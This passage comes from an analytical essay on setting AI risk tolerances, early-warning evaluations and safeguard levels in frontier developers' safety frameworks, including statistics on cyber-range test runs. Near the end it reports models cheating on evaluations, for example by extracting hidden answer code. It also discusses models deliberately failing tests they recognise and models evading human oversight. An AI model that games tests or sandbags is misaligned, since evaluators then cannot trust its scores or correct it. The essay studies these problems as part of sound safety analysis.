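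The calculation gives nearly the same result for a model that never completed the simulated attack as for one that usually did, even though it is meant to connect capability to safeguards. With GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model that completed the attack in 2 of 10 runs, the added harm is still $55.9 billion. With a model that never completed it, the added harm is $49.9 billion and the exposure target is 2%. This is because only the rows for large companies use the simulation result. The first two rows, which make up 73% of the total, rest on assumptions that do not change with it.

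The total may also leave out a large effect, because it counts extra attempts but not any improvement in the attempts that criminals would have made anyway. If existing attackers in the first three rows reached the success rates that the paper assumes for new attempts, they would cause roughly another $96 billion of harm. The total would then be about $164 billion, and the target for the $1 billion limit would be 0.6%. The total could instead be too high, because the paper assumes that AI does not help defenders. If better defences offset three quarters of the harm in the first two rows, the total would fall to $30.7 billion.

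The $1 billion limit is also a difficulty. Anterola and colleagues take it from California's SB 53, which applies it to a single incident, but they compare it with harm added up over a year. They acknowledge the mismatch and use the figure only as a rough reference. Most of their total consists of small crimes, such as phishing attacks that cost $10,000 each. A million of those would exceed $1 billion, even though none would be catastrophic under the law.

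The paper's inputs also give a rough chance of a single large incident. Only attacks on critical infrastructure and whole countries cost more than $1 billion on average, and the model adds about 0.0026 successful ones a year, or one every 380 years. But it also adds 0.35 successful attacks a year through suppliers, which cost $500 million on average. If one in ten of those cost more than $1 billion, the combined rate would be one every 27 years. To meet the limit of 1 in 2,000 per year from the earlier example of a shared global tolerance, the developer would have to cut exposure to 19% without these supplier attacks, or to 1.3% with them. The developer therefore also needs to know how much costs vary around their average to set safeguards against rare disasters.

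### Asking experts for the inputs

Anterola and colleagues chose most of their inputs themselves, and say that structured expert judgement and better data should replace those inputs. SaferAI had already developed a way to collect such judgements. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes the general method, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies it to nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. An earlier pilot, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), had linked one benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) to one part of a risk model.

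Researchers first take figures for the world without AI from crime statistics, case studies and security companies. Experts then estimate how each figure would change as models improve. For instance, they might be told the hardest coding task that a model can solve more than nine times out of ten, and asked how likely a crime group with full access to that model would be to develop a certain kind of malware. Each expert answers for about five tasks of increasing difficulty, which gives a rough curve from test results to probabilities. Campos and colleagues suggest using such a survey to set a capability threshold, by asking experts which task a model must be able to do before it raises a crime group's chance of planting malware in a major company by ten percentage points.

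For every question, each expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and how confident they are that the truth lies between them. The experts then discuss their answers with experienced forecasters, and each revises their own. For the cyber study, Murray and colleagues approached 43 specialists, and nine took part. Their scenario, ransomware attacks against small and medium-sized firms, had ten parts, so a full set of answers would have meant 50 estimates from each person. The researchers reduced the work by skipping steps that already succeeded at least 85% of the time without AI.

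To combine the answers, a computer picks an expert at random, draws one value from each of that expert's ranges and multiplies them through the risk model. Repeating this many times produces a spread of possible yearly harm. A cautious developer can base its control threshold on the upper end of the spread. If Model A most likely added $100 million but had a one in ten chance of adding more than $300 million, a developer that wanted 90% confidence would cut exposure to about 3% instead of 10%.

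The experts assume that attackers have complete access to the model, so their answers describe inherent risk. Murray and colleagues would work out what share of the wider hazard a scenario represents, then scale down the tolerance to match. For example, if ransomware against smaller firms represented a tenth of all cyber harm, it might get $1 million of the $10 million tolerance. The developer would then calculate the risk reduction it needs and measure whether its safeguards achieve it. The scaling is a weak point because experts could judge only very specific scenarios, and the researchers have no reliable way to combine these into a total risk.

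In a test of the method, the cyber study's researchers secretly falsified 3 of 12 baseline probabilities before sending them to an expert reviewer, who objected to all three. This suggests experts can recognise bad figures for attacks they know, although the test had only one reviewer. Estimates of what AI would change were much less settled. The nine specialists disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, and their disagreement about quantities grew as the tasks got harder. One specialist gave a figure that was a third of the baseline, apparently because they had overlooked the baseline.

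Human experts estimated the effects of AI for only one of the nine scenarios. For the other eight, the researchers had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, answer as five invented experts, and one human specialist checked the results. Where they could compare the model with the human experts, its probabilities were within 6% of theirs on average, but its estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. The human and simulated experts' estimates of the total increase in risk sometimes differed by more than a factor of ten. For state espionage and for ransomware against large firms, the simulated experts' answers implied that the AI of the time reduced the risk. The researchers attribute this partly to simulated experts giving narrower ranges than the baseline had. They advise against using their exact numbers for decisions.

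Consulting more experts would not remove every source of error. The method does not account for more criminals joining in when attacks become more likely to succeed, and Jackson and colleagues say that risk models rarely have a good reason to treat their parts as independent. A risk model with ten parts has 45 pairs that might be related. One mistake could also affect every part at once. For example, if an AI model's score understates its ability because the model deliberately underperformed, all the estimates that depend on the score will be too low. Averaging over more experts would make those estimates look more certain without correcting them.

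### Why biology gave no usable number

Anterola and colleagues tried the same formula on biological weapons, measuring harm in deaths instead of dollars. They divided an attack into six stages, from choosing an agent to avoiding detection, but did not calculate an expected number of deaths. Sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that there is no useful record of how often people attempt them, how often the attacks succeed or how many people die. A bad estimate for cybercrime will eventually conflict with the data, but in biology experts have to judge how well a hypothetical attacker would do at something nobody has observed from start to finish.

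Uncertainty grows quickly when several uncertain estimates are multiplied. Suppose, using invented ranges, that experts put the number of attempts between 0.01 and 1 a year, the chance of success between 0.1% and 10%, and the deaths per success between 1,000 and 1 million. Expected deaths would then lie between 0.01 and 100,000 a year. With a tolerance of one death a year, the lowest estimate would require no safeguards, while the highest would require cutting exposure to 0.001% of its level without safeguards.

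Tests of AI models do not narrow the range enough. Leading models score about 52% on a test of practical virology knowledge, compared with about 22% for human experts, but the test covers only part of one stage. Anthropic's own trials with people come closer to covering the whole task. Participants' written plans scored 1.82 times higher with Claude Opus 4 than without it, and 1.97 times higher with Claude Opus 4.5, just under the company's warning level of 2. A later model, Claude Opus 4.6, seemed slightly less helpful. The trials were small and Anthropic published no confidence intervals, so these differences may be noise. Other researchers cannot repeat the trials. Anterola and colleagues found no biological test that covers the whole chain, that outsiders have validated, and that leaves room for better models to score higher.

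The paper cites the physical stages of an attack as some reassurance, because a chatbot helps less with them and failure is still likely. Those stages keep the overall chance of success low, but they do not limit how much a model multiplies it. If a model raised the chance of completing the planning stage from 10% to 100% and changed nothing else, the chance of a successful attack would rise tenfold, however hard the laboratory work remained. Whether that is tolerable depends on the original chance, which nobody knows. The physical barriers are also weakening as AI tools start to help with laboratory work.

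The method did produce a list of missing evidence. The most useful addition would be expert estimates, with explicit ranges, of how much AI helps at each stage, especially the practical stages. A group led by FAR.AI, a research organisation, is working on this. Until such estimates exist, a developer can still require strong safeguards for biology, but cannot derive their strength from a numerical tolerance the way the cyber calculation does.

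### Automated AI research

Models that automate AI research could speed up AI progress and so worsen cyberattacks, biological threats and loss of control, but there is no precedent for estimating how much. For these models, Anterola and colleagues therefore proposed limiting the speed of progress instead of expected harm. A company crosses the limit if AI makes the company's progress at least five times faster than the past trend for at least three months.

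They derived this from thresholds the companies had already published. Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of the rate of progress, which adds an extra year of progress over one year. OpenAI's is a fivefold speed-up for "several months". If "several" means three, that is fifteen months of progress in three months, which is also an extra year.

The paper measures progress with an index that the research group Epoch AI builds from many benchmarks. On Anthropic's version of the index, the company's best score rose 16 points in the 134 days between Claude Opus 4.5 and Mythos Preview, or about 44 points a year. The earlier trend was about 16 points a year, so progress was 2.7 times the earlier rate, which is below the limit. An error of a factor of two would reverse that conclusion. The index also can't show whether the acceleration came from AI or from the company buying more computing power,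 although faster progress might call for more safeguards either way.

A speed limit can be checked from published scores, which is an advantage over the biology model. But it doesn't set a tolerated level of harm, so it can't be used to work out how strong safeguards must be. A company that crossed the limit would know that it had to do more, but not how much more.

### What survives a tenfold error

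Of the three calculations, only the cyber one produces a target for safeguards, so it is the one worth testing. Its best-supported inputs are the $500 billion total, which researchers estimated from surveys and spending, and the 60% success rate, which comes from a direct test. Even these are rough. Six successes in ten runs are compatible with a true rate from 26% to 88%, and the test used a simulated network rather than a real company's. The paper's alternative method, which multiplies the probabilities of the separate steps, gives a success rate of only 8.4% for the same kind of attack.

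The other inputs are the authors' guesses, with no measurements to support them. They include the number of extra attacks, the division of the $500 billion among the ten kinds of attack, and the exposure factor for each type of release. For a service open only to vetted customers, the factor ranges from 0.1% for the least skilled attackers to 9% for the most skilled, who can more easily pose as legitimate users.

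The next table shows how the added yearly harm would change if the central estimates were ten times too high or too low.

| Type of release | Ten times lower | Central estimate | Ten times higher | Compared with $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public access | $6.8 billion | $67.9 billion | $679 billion | Always above |
| Public access with safety filters | $3.9 billion | $39.3 billion | $393 billion | Always above |
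| Vetted customers only | $0.03 billion | $0.32 billion | $3.2 billion | Depends on the error |
| Developer's own staff only | Under $0.001 billion | Under $0.01 billion | Under $0.1 billion | Always below |

Unrestricted public access would exceed the limit even with a tenfold error, and the finding for a service with ordinary filters would also hold. Internal use stays below the limit as long as nobody steals the weights, a risk the paper assumes is close to zero. The finding for vetted customers, which a developer would most want to rely on when deciding how to release a dangerous model, does not hold with a tenfold error.

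Several errors at once could overturn even the result for public access. Suppose cybercrime costs $100 billion a year instead of $500 billion, better defences cancel out all the added harm from the less skilled attacks, and 8.4% is the right success rate for attacks on large companies. The added harm would then be about $0.55 billion, below the limit. The paper considers each possibility separately, but not all three together. All three are unlikely to be true, so the result for public access is still fairly strong.

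The exact target of 1.5% is much less well supported. Given the uncertainty in the $500 billion figure alone, the target could be anywhere from 0.7% to 7%. A developer that wanted to allow for harm ten times larger than estimated would have to aim for 0.15%, and showing that safeguards achieve such a reduction is a separate problem.

For cybercrime, at least, better evidence could narrow these ranges. One of SaferAI's risk models predicts that ransomware attacks per criminal group will rise substantially once AI can solve nearly all of BountyBench, a benchmark of real software flaws. Security companies should be able to detect a rise that large. It would be hard to prove that AI caused it, because AI models, criminals and defences all change at the same time, but if no rise appeared, SaferAI would have good reason to revise the risk model's estimates.

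## Early-warning tests and the response plan

Even when a developer knows how strong its safeguards must be, it needs time to build them. Training and checking a new classifier can take months, and so can moving a model's weights to a more secure system. An early-warning evaluation has to detect growing capabilities early enough to leave that time. A response plan sets out in advance what a result means and who may delay a release, so that managers don't have to decide these things when a finished product is waiting.

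### Choosing a test that fires early

A good early-warning test needs some of the same skills as the dangerous task but is easier. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built one such test, The Last Ones, which is the 32-step attack from the cybercrime calculation. A model starts with access to a network of about 20 machines and has to reach a protected database and steal the data. A human expert would need roughly 20 hours, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Nobody defends the network, so a model will probably complete the test before it can automate attacks on "reasonably hardened targets", which is one of the two ways to reach OpenAI's High threshold for cyber capability.

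Anterola and colleagues propose stronger safeguards once a model can complete the whole attack. That is a fairly late signal, because models had been getting further into the attack for months before any finished it. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, completed 11 steps on average, and Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 in February 2026. Mythos Preview, one of the first two models to finish, averaged 22 in April. A threshold of 16 steps would have triggered the stronger safeguards two months before the first full completion.

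Progress is not always that gradual. AISI later built a harder range called Zero Energy, which has stronger security and no deliberately planted attack route. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, while the two newer models succeeded in every run they completed. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11, and an infrastructure fault stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) explains. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching and that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. Even so, a developer that used the first success on Zero Energy as its warning would have had no advance warning.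 Developers need several tests of different difficulty and a count of partial progress on each.

### How large the margin should be

The gap between the warning and the threshold has to cover everything that could make the model more dangerous before the next test. Users may find better prompts or connect the model to better tools, and the developer may train it further.

Anthropic's 2023 policy used a sixfold buffer, measured in effective compute, which combines the computation used in training with improvements in algorithms. If a new model performs as well as an older design would with four times the training computation, effective compute has risen fourfold. If a model would reach the threshold at 600 units, a sixfold buffer puts the warning at 100. A developer that tests after every fourfold increase might find a model at 99 units, just below the warning, and test again at 396, still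 below the threshold. But if users meanwhile discovered prompts that improved performance as much as doubling effective compute would, the model would perform as if it were at 792 units, above the threshold.

Anthropic dropped the fixed buffer in October 2024, explaining in its policy's changelog that the science of evaluations was not mature enough to predict precisely how large the buffer needed to be. It also stopped specifying the tests in advance. Fixed tests could miss new risks or be much stricter than the threshold, and the most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one.

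The company instead required an affirmative case that a model was far enough from each threshold. By May 2025, Anthropic was asking for four things in such a case:

- an argument that it had identified the main ways someone could cause harm with the model
- strong evidence from tests that the model lacked the necessary skills
- a demonstration that people with a realistic attacker's resources could not get useful results from it
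- an informal forecast of how much further training and better prompting would raise the scores before the next round of tests

This is better evidence than a single ratio because it includes the reasons for a result as well as the result, but it is harder to check. An outsider with the data could tell whether a buffer was sixfold, whereas the company decides what counts as "sufficiently far". If a model was just below a threshold, the company's Responsible Scaling Officer was allowed, but not required, to limit further training to less than the usual fourfold increase. The policy in force since July 2026 is even less specific. In it, Anthropic says it can't yet give detailed advance notice of which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold.

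Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses alert thresholds to flag models that might reach a critical level before their next full assessment. These thresholds can draw on expert judgement as well as test scores, and the framework gives no figure for how far below the critical level they should be. When a model reaches an alert threshold, the company assesses how close it is to the critical level and draws up a response plan. If the model is far from that level and its risks are acceptable, the plan may simply be to move the alert threshold. That is sensible when a test was too easy, but a company in a hurry could do the same to dismiss a real warning. It would help outsiders tell the difference if the company recorded its reason for each move before deciding whether to release the model.

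In April 2026 the company added Tracked Capability Levels, which sit below its critical levels. Flynn, King and Dragan's *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), updated that month, describes their aim as spotting less extreme risks sooner. Crossing an alert threshold only starts an investigation, but a Tracked Capability Level marks a capability that is dangerous in itself, so the company has to reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level before releasing the model externally. The two levels so far cover weapons that could cause "significant" rather than "severe" harm, and models stealthy and aware enough of their situation that they might undermine human control.

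*Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a post by a member of the research organisation GovAI, welcomes the earlier trigger but criticises both definitions. DeepMind's framework does not explain how significant harm differs from severe harm, or which tests would show that a model is stealthy enough. Until it does, the weapons level could take effect at any point between a minor incident and a catastrophe.

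### How often to test

The margin and the testing schedule depend on each other, because capability keeps growing between tests and while engineers prepare the safeguards. Suppose that a capability doubles every D months, that the developer tests every T months and needs R months to respond, and that better prompting could multiply performance by E. The margin should then be at least

E × 2^((T + R) ÷ D)

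AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* provides an estimate of D for cyber capability. AISI measures the length of the tasks models can complete as the time a human expert would need. In February 2026, it estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. With tests every three months, three months to respond and an invented factor of 1.5 for better prompting, the margin is about 3.6. If the threshold were tasks that take an expert 20 hours, the warning should fire at 5.5 hours. With tests every six months and six months to respond, the margin would be 8.8 and the warning would have to fire at about 2.3 hours.

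The calculation's accuracy depends on the trend estimate. The previous November, AISI had estimated a doubling every eight months, which would have given a margin of 2.5 instead of 3.6. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends, and AISI could not tell whether they marked a new, faster one. A developer should therefore choose a larger margin than the formula gives and recalculate it after every surprising model.

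Anthropic originally ran its full set of tests at least every three months. In 2024 it extended the interval to six months, or until effective compute had risen fourfold if that came sooner, because teams were spending time repeating tests instead of improving them. Better tests may well be worth the delay, but at AISI's February rate, task length grows by a factor of 2.4 in six months, compared with 1.6 in three.

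Developers can run short automated tests between thorough ones. Google DeepMind checks new versions of a model after each round of refinement, using general benchmarks and sometimes lighter versions of its early-warning tests. It fully assesses a new frontier model before the first external release, and repeats the assessment for a later version only if that version is meaningfully more capable and the company thinks this could undermine its case that the risk is acceptable. This schedule saves effort, but staff may start using a new model, and a thief could take its weights, before the full assessment.

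### Acting when the tests are inconclusive

Tests often leave a developer unsure whether a model has crossed a threshold. Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, if the company could not show that a model was far enough below the threshold, it would treat the model as having crossed it. It would apply the stronger safeguards and run a follow-up assessment to confirm that the model did not also need the next level of protection.

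Anthropic used this rule in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 protections before determining whether the model required them. The threshold was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make weapons capable of mass casualties. Waiting for a clear answer would have meant delaying the release or selling the model with weaker protections while the tests continued. OpenAI applied similar reasoning in August 2026, when it could not rule out that its upcoming model Astra had reached its Critical level for cybersecurity.

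The rule makes sense because leaving out necessary safeguards can do far more damage than applying unnecessary ones. Suppose the safeguards would cost a developer $20 million in engineering and lost customers, while releasing a model past the threshold without them would cause $1 billion in expected harm. If the safeguards prevented all of that harm, they would be worth applying whenever the chance that the model was past the threshold exceeded 20 ÷ 1,000, or 2%. A developer that was 90% sure the model was below the threshold should still apply them, because the remaining 10% chance is above 2%.

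In its policy, Anthropic wrote of ruling out a risk "to our satisfaction" but did not say how sure it had to be. No test can bring the probability to zero, so a company would treat every model as dangerous if it demanded certainty, and would never use the rule if it were easily satisfied. Stating a probability in advance, such as the 2% in this example, would solve this problem.

The rule also becomes harder to follow as models improve. Once a developer has applied the stronger safeguards, it has to rule out that the model has reached the next threshold, and the safeguards for that threshold may not exist yet. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, it had not yet specified its ASL-4 protections.

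### What ten runs can show

A model may succeed at an attack on one attempt and fail on the next, so testers repeat the attempt, usually ten times on The Last Ones. Anterola and colleagues report that GPT-5.5 succeeded in 2 of 10 attempts. Its true success rate, the share it would complete over thousands of runs, could be far from 20%. A standard method, the Clopper–Pearson or "exact" interval, gives a range of about 3% to 56% for the true rates compatible with this result at 95% confidence. At the lower end of that range, a model would succeed two or more times in ten only 2.5% of the time, and at the upper end it would succeed two or fewer times equally rarely.

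If a model fails all ten runs, the lower end is zero and the upper end is the rate p for which

(1 − p)^10 = 0.025, so p ≈ 0.31

A model that never succeeded in the test could therefore still succeed in nearly a third of real attempts. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) notes that some data on the range come from only five runs per model. If all five runs failed, the true success rate could still be as high as 52%.

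| Model | Full completions of The Last Ones | True success rates compatible with the result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0 of 15 | 0% to 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 0% to 31% |
| Kimi K3 | 1 of 10 | 0.25% to 45% |
| GPT-5.5 (figure used by Anterola and colleagues) | 2 of 10 | 3% to 56% |
| GPT-5.5 (AISI's figure) | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |

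Anterola and colleagues list the success rates of both Claude Opus models as below 5%, but there were too few runs to show this. A model would have to fail 72 runs in a row for the upper end of its confidence interval to fall below 5%. AISI estimates that a full-length run with either model costs about $85, so 72 runs would cost about $6,100, which is trivial for a frontier developer.

The trigger that Anterola and colleagues propose has a related problem. It fires when the lower end of the exact interval is above zero, a rule they chose so that the decision would not depend on "a single noisy draw". But one success is always enough to fire it, because a model whose true success rate was zero could never succeed. With 1 success in 10 runs, the lower end is 1 − 0.975^(1/10), or about 0.25%. With 1 success in 1,000 runs, it is about 0.0025%. The rule therefore gives no protection against a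 lucky run.

The proposed trigger would, for example, treat Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, the same as Mythos Preview. TechInformed reported that Kimi K3 completed the range once in ten attempts; Mythos Preview succeeded six times. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by UK AISI and the US government's AI testing centre, CAISI, found Kimi K3 significantly weaker than the most recent leading models.

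A single success may still be a reasonable trigger for an early warning, since a false alarm does less harm than a missed warning. A more serious weakness is that ten runs are too few to reliably detect a low success rate. A model with a true success rate of 10% has a 35% chance of failing all ten, and one with a rate of 5% has a 60% chance.

A developer could guard against luck by requiring the lower end to exceed 5%, which takes three successes in ten, but misses would then be even more common. A model with a true rate of 20% would get three or more successes only about a third of the time. GPT-5.5 would set off the trigger on AISI's result but not on the other one.

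A better trigger would use the upper end of the interval, following the same logic as the "cannot rule out" rule. The developer would choose the highest success rate it could accept without acting, say 10%, and would start its response plan unless the tests ruled out anything higher. Ruling out a rate above 10% would take 36 runs without a success. Ten runs could never clear a model, so the developer would have a reason to test more instead of less.

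### Why warnings fail

A test stops giving useful warnings once models score close to the maximum. Leading models now solve about 93% of Cybench, the benchmark in the fictional rule that required better security at 60%. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol had similar scores, 100% and 94%, on a network-attack test described in Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, but on Zero Energy, Astra succeeded in every completed run and Sol in none. AISI's set of shorter cyber tasks has the same problem, as Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks every time.

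AISI limits each attempt at those shorter tasks to 2.5 million tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes. The limit allows fair comparisons between models but understates what they can do. On The Last Ones, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and AISI expects more improvement beyond that. A run of 100 million tokens costs about $85, so a criminal group could buy one ten times as long for around $850. Anterola and colleagues would fix the budget at 100 million tokens so that results are comparable. An early-warning test should also include some runs with as many tokens as a serious attacker would pay for.

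Scores can be too low if testers do not bring out a model's full abilities. AISI thinks it slightly underestimated models with downloadable weights because it did not adapt its setup to them. Anthropic's 2025 policy called for testing versions without safety training, so that refusals did not hide what a model could do, and using the prompts and tools a realistic attacker would have. Google DeepMind also uses its own experience as evidence when assessing automated AI research, because it does not expect outsiders to try harder than its own researchers to speed up that work.

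A developer that tests only the first version of a model can miss capabilities that appear in a later version. The first version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 runs, and a later version did so in 6 of 10. That difference could easily be chance, but the later version also completed Cooling Tower, a second range that no model had finished before, in 3 of 10 runs.

Cheating makes results even harder to interpret. METR (2026) estimated the length of software tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half of the time. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success, which is beyond what the tasks can reliably measure. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. AISI found in July 2026 that all five leading models it tested on cyber tasks tried to cheat, according to Cloud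 Security Alliance's *Every Frontier Model Cheated* (2026). A model that cheats may be incapable of the real task, or may only have found an easier way to get the score. The developer should therefore treat the result as unresolved, not as evidence that the model lacks the capability.

A model that recognises a test could also fail on purpose. Anthropic acknowledges in its current policy that AI may become better at detecting and manipulating tests. Repeating the test would not expose this, because 72 deliberate failures produce the same interval as 72 genuine ones. Testers can look for odd patterns, such as failing easy steps after managing harder ones. They can also train a copy briefly on similar tasks and see whether its score rises more than the training should explain. A clean result on either check would be reassuring but would not prove that the model had performed as well as it could.

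### Turning a warning into action

A response plan has to name someone who can delay a release. Anthropic gives the decision to its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who under the 2025 policy had to inform the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust before deploying a model. Since 2026, the board and the trust must approve a risk report if the case for proceeding relies heavily on marginal risk. Anthropic's arrangement makes clear who is responsible, although the chief executive is also responsible for the company's revenue. Google DeepMind's framework refers only to the "appropriate governance function". The GovAI post criticizes the framework for not specifying who can block a deployment or what happens when internal teams disagree.

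Deadlines matter just as much. In 2025 Anthropic aimed to finish testing and reach a decision within about a month of a model becoming notably more capable. Its current policy requires it to publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than earlier models. The 30 days start only when the company makes that determination, so a slow internal debate could delay the analysis without breaking the deadline. Counting from the date of the test result would prevent this.

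The plan also needs measures that engineers can apply quickly while they build the full safeguards. Anthropic's 2025 list included blocking some responses, switching to a weaker model for dangerous subjects and moving the weights to an isolated network. If those were not enough, the company would withdraw the model or delete its weights.

The following plan applies these points to the network attack range. The trigger levels and deadlines are illustrative, and each deadline is counted from when its trigger occurs.

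| Trigger | Action | Deadline | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective compute has risen fourfold, three months have passed, or a major new tool is available | Run the full set of tests, with at least 36 runs on the range and some at a serious attacker's budget | 14 days | Head of evaluations |
| The model completes an average of 16 or more of the 32 steps | Start building the next level of safeguards, test monthly and recalculate the margin | 7 days to start | Safety officer |
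| The model completes the whole attack at least once, or there are too few runs to rule out a 10% success rate | Treat the model as past the threshold: stop any wider release, restrict staff access and isolate the weights | 24 hours | Safety officer, whom only the board can overrule |
| Testers find cheating or signs of deliberate failure | Withdraw any all-clear based on those runs and have outside testers repeat them | 14 days | Head of evaluations |
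| The full safeguards are not ready after 60 days | Keep the restrictions, withdraw any version already in public use and pause training of more capable models | Same day | Chief executive, reporting to the board |
| New evidence puts the model well below the threshold | Publish the reasons, then lift the restrictions and reset the warning level | After an outside reviewer agrees | Chief executive and safety officer jointly |

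## Which safeguards are required at which level

Engineers who receive an early warning need to know which safeguards to build. Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI have each published a list of safeguards for each capability threshold, but the lists call for quite different safeguards for similar models.

Google DeepMind matches safeguards to capability levels in version 3.1 of its framework, from April 2026, and Anthropic does so in version 3.4 of its policy, in force since July 2026. OpenAI's equivalent document dates from April 2025. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company said in August 2026 that it was rewriting this document. OpenAI still used the 2025 thresholds when it released its model Astra in September.

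| What the model can do | Google DeepMind | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic training make known biological or chemical weapons | Security level 2+ | ASL-3 protections | "High" security practices; safeguards against misuse before external release |
| Help experts make new kinds of weapon | No separate threshold | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3, covering more uses; recommends RAND level 4 to the industry | Halt development until a standard exists |
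| Greatly help with severe cyberattacks | Security level 2+ | No threshold | As for known weapons, plus safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use |
| Find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems on its own | No separate threshold | No threshold | Halt development until a standard exists |
| Change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings | Security level 2+ (exploratory) | No threshold | Outside the 2025 framework |
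| Evade human oversight | Security the company judges adequate; regular assessments of the remaining risk | Public risk reports; recommends that developers argue sabotage will not happen | Other safeguards must withstand it if the model is High or Critical in another area |
| Speed up AI research | Security level 3 | As for full automation, if AI progress doubles | "High" security practices |
| Fully automate AI research | Security level 4, if the whole field adopts it | Research projects on security, complete logs of AI development; recommends RAND level 4 to the industry | Halt development until a standard exists |

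The thresholds in each row are similar but not identical. For example, Google DeepMind's weapons threshold also covers nuclear and radiological weapons. In the OpenAI column, "misalignment" means that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend.

The three companies agree most on known weapons, where they all combine protecting the weights with safeguards on use. They differ most on a model that could do the work of a research team. Google DeepMind recommends a security level for such a model, Anthropic promises research and record-keeping, and OpenAI's framework calls for stopping development.

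### Security levels and the thieves they should stop

The numbered levels come from RAND's 2024 report on protecting model weights, which sorts attackers by skill, money and time. A developer reaches a level when it can probably stop attackers of that strength.

| RAND level | Attacker it should stop | Rough size of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One skilled person, several weeks, $10,000 |
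| 3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced people, several months, $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state agencies in their routine operations | A hundred specialists, a year, $10 million |
| 5 | The most capable states, on their highest priorities | A thousand experts, several years, $1 billion |

Weight theft needs its own scale because a developer cannot undo it. When users find a way around a model's refusals, the developer can usually block the method and ban the accounts. But someone who steals the weights can copy them and run them on other computers, where the developer cannot update them or switch them off. If the thief posts the weights online, anyone can use them.

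A small chance of theft can therefore use up a whole risk tolerance. In the earlier example, Model B added $1 billion of expected yearly harm when unprotected, and the tolerance was $10 million. If there were a 1% chance each year that thieves would take its weights and spread them, the expected harm would be $10 million, counting one year of harm after the theft. That would leave no room in the tolerance for misuse through the developer's own service. None of the three frameworks gives a probability of theft at any security level, so nobody can do this calculation from their figures.

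Google DeepMind recommends level 2+, which it introduced in version 3.1 of its framework, for its three misuse thresholds. Level 2+ adds measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers to RAND's level 2. These may include a team dedicated to insider risk, background checks on staff with sensitive access, checks of training data for tampering, and a round-the-clock search for intruders. RAND's level 3 is meant to stop much the same people, but Google DeepMind reserves some measures for that level, such as controls that prevent any one person from reaching the weights alone.

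Google gives a reason for each choice. It argues that people with few resources would gain the most from a model's help with weapons, and that they are unlikely to be able to steal the model. States might well want a model that is good at cyberattacks, but defenders can automate their work too, so Google thinks higher security would slow innovation too much to be worthwhile. It expects harm from manipulation to develop more slowly, which gives society time to respond.

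The reasoning about weapons assumes that the thief and the eventual user are the same person. A crime syndicate with no interest in biology could steal the weights to sell them, or publish them after a failed extortion attempt. The people the model would help most would then have it without needing to steal it. Google DeepMind says that a leak of such a model could be "highly damaging", which seems a better argument for level 3 than for 2+.

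Models that speed up AI research get level 3 because a thief could use one to build something more dangerous. Google DeepMind does not recommend level 4 for these models because it expects the acceleration to come from models built into a company's systems, which would make stolen weights less useful on their own. It recommends level 4 once a model can replace any of its teams working on AI capabilities at about the same cost. None of the three companies calls for level 5 at any threshold, although the most capable states might want to steal a model that can replace such a team.

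OpenAI's security standard for High models is a list of practices rather than a level on RAND's scale. The practices include strong authentication, limits on each employee's access, approval by several people for changes to critical systems, continuous monitoring and external audits. An auditor could check most of these. But the list doesn't include a level of attacker that the practices should stop, and a company could follow all of them and still have its weights stolen by a team with a $1 million budget.

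Anthropic mentions RAND's level 4 only in its recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following alone. Its own plan for known weapons refers back to ASL-3.

### What ASL-3 contains and whom it leaves out

Anthropic promises to maintain or improve the ASL-3 protections it first applied to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. The deployment protections include classifiers at least as robust as its first Constitutional Classifiers, programs it trained using written rules about permitted and forbidden content. Trusted users can get exemptions, since a vaccine researcher, for example, may have good reason to ask questions that the classifiers would block. Anthropic also pays outsiders who find ways around the safeguards, has experts attack the safeguards to test them, and gathers intelligence on people who might try to get around them.

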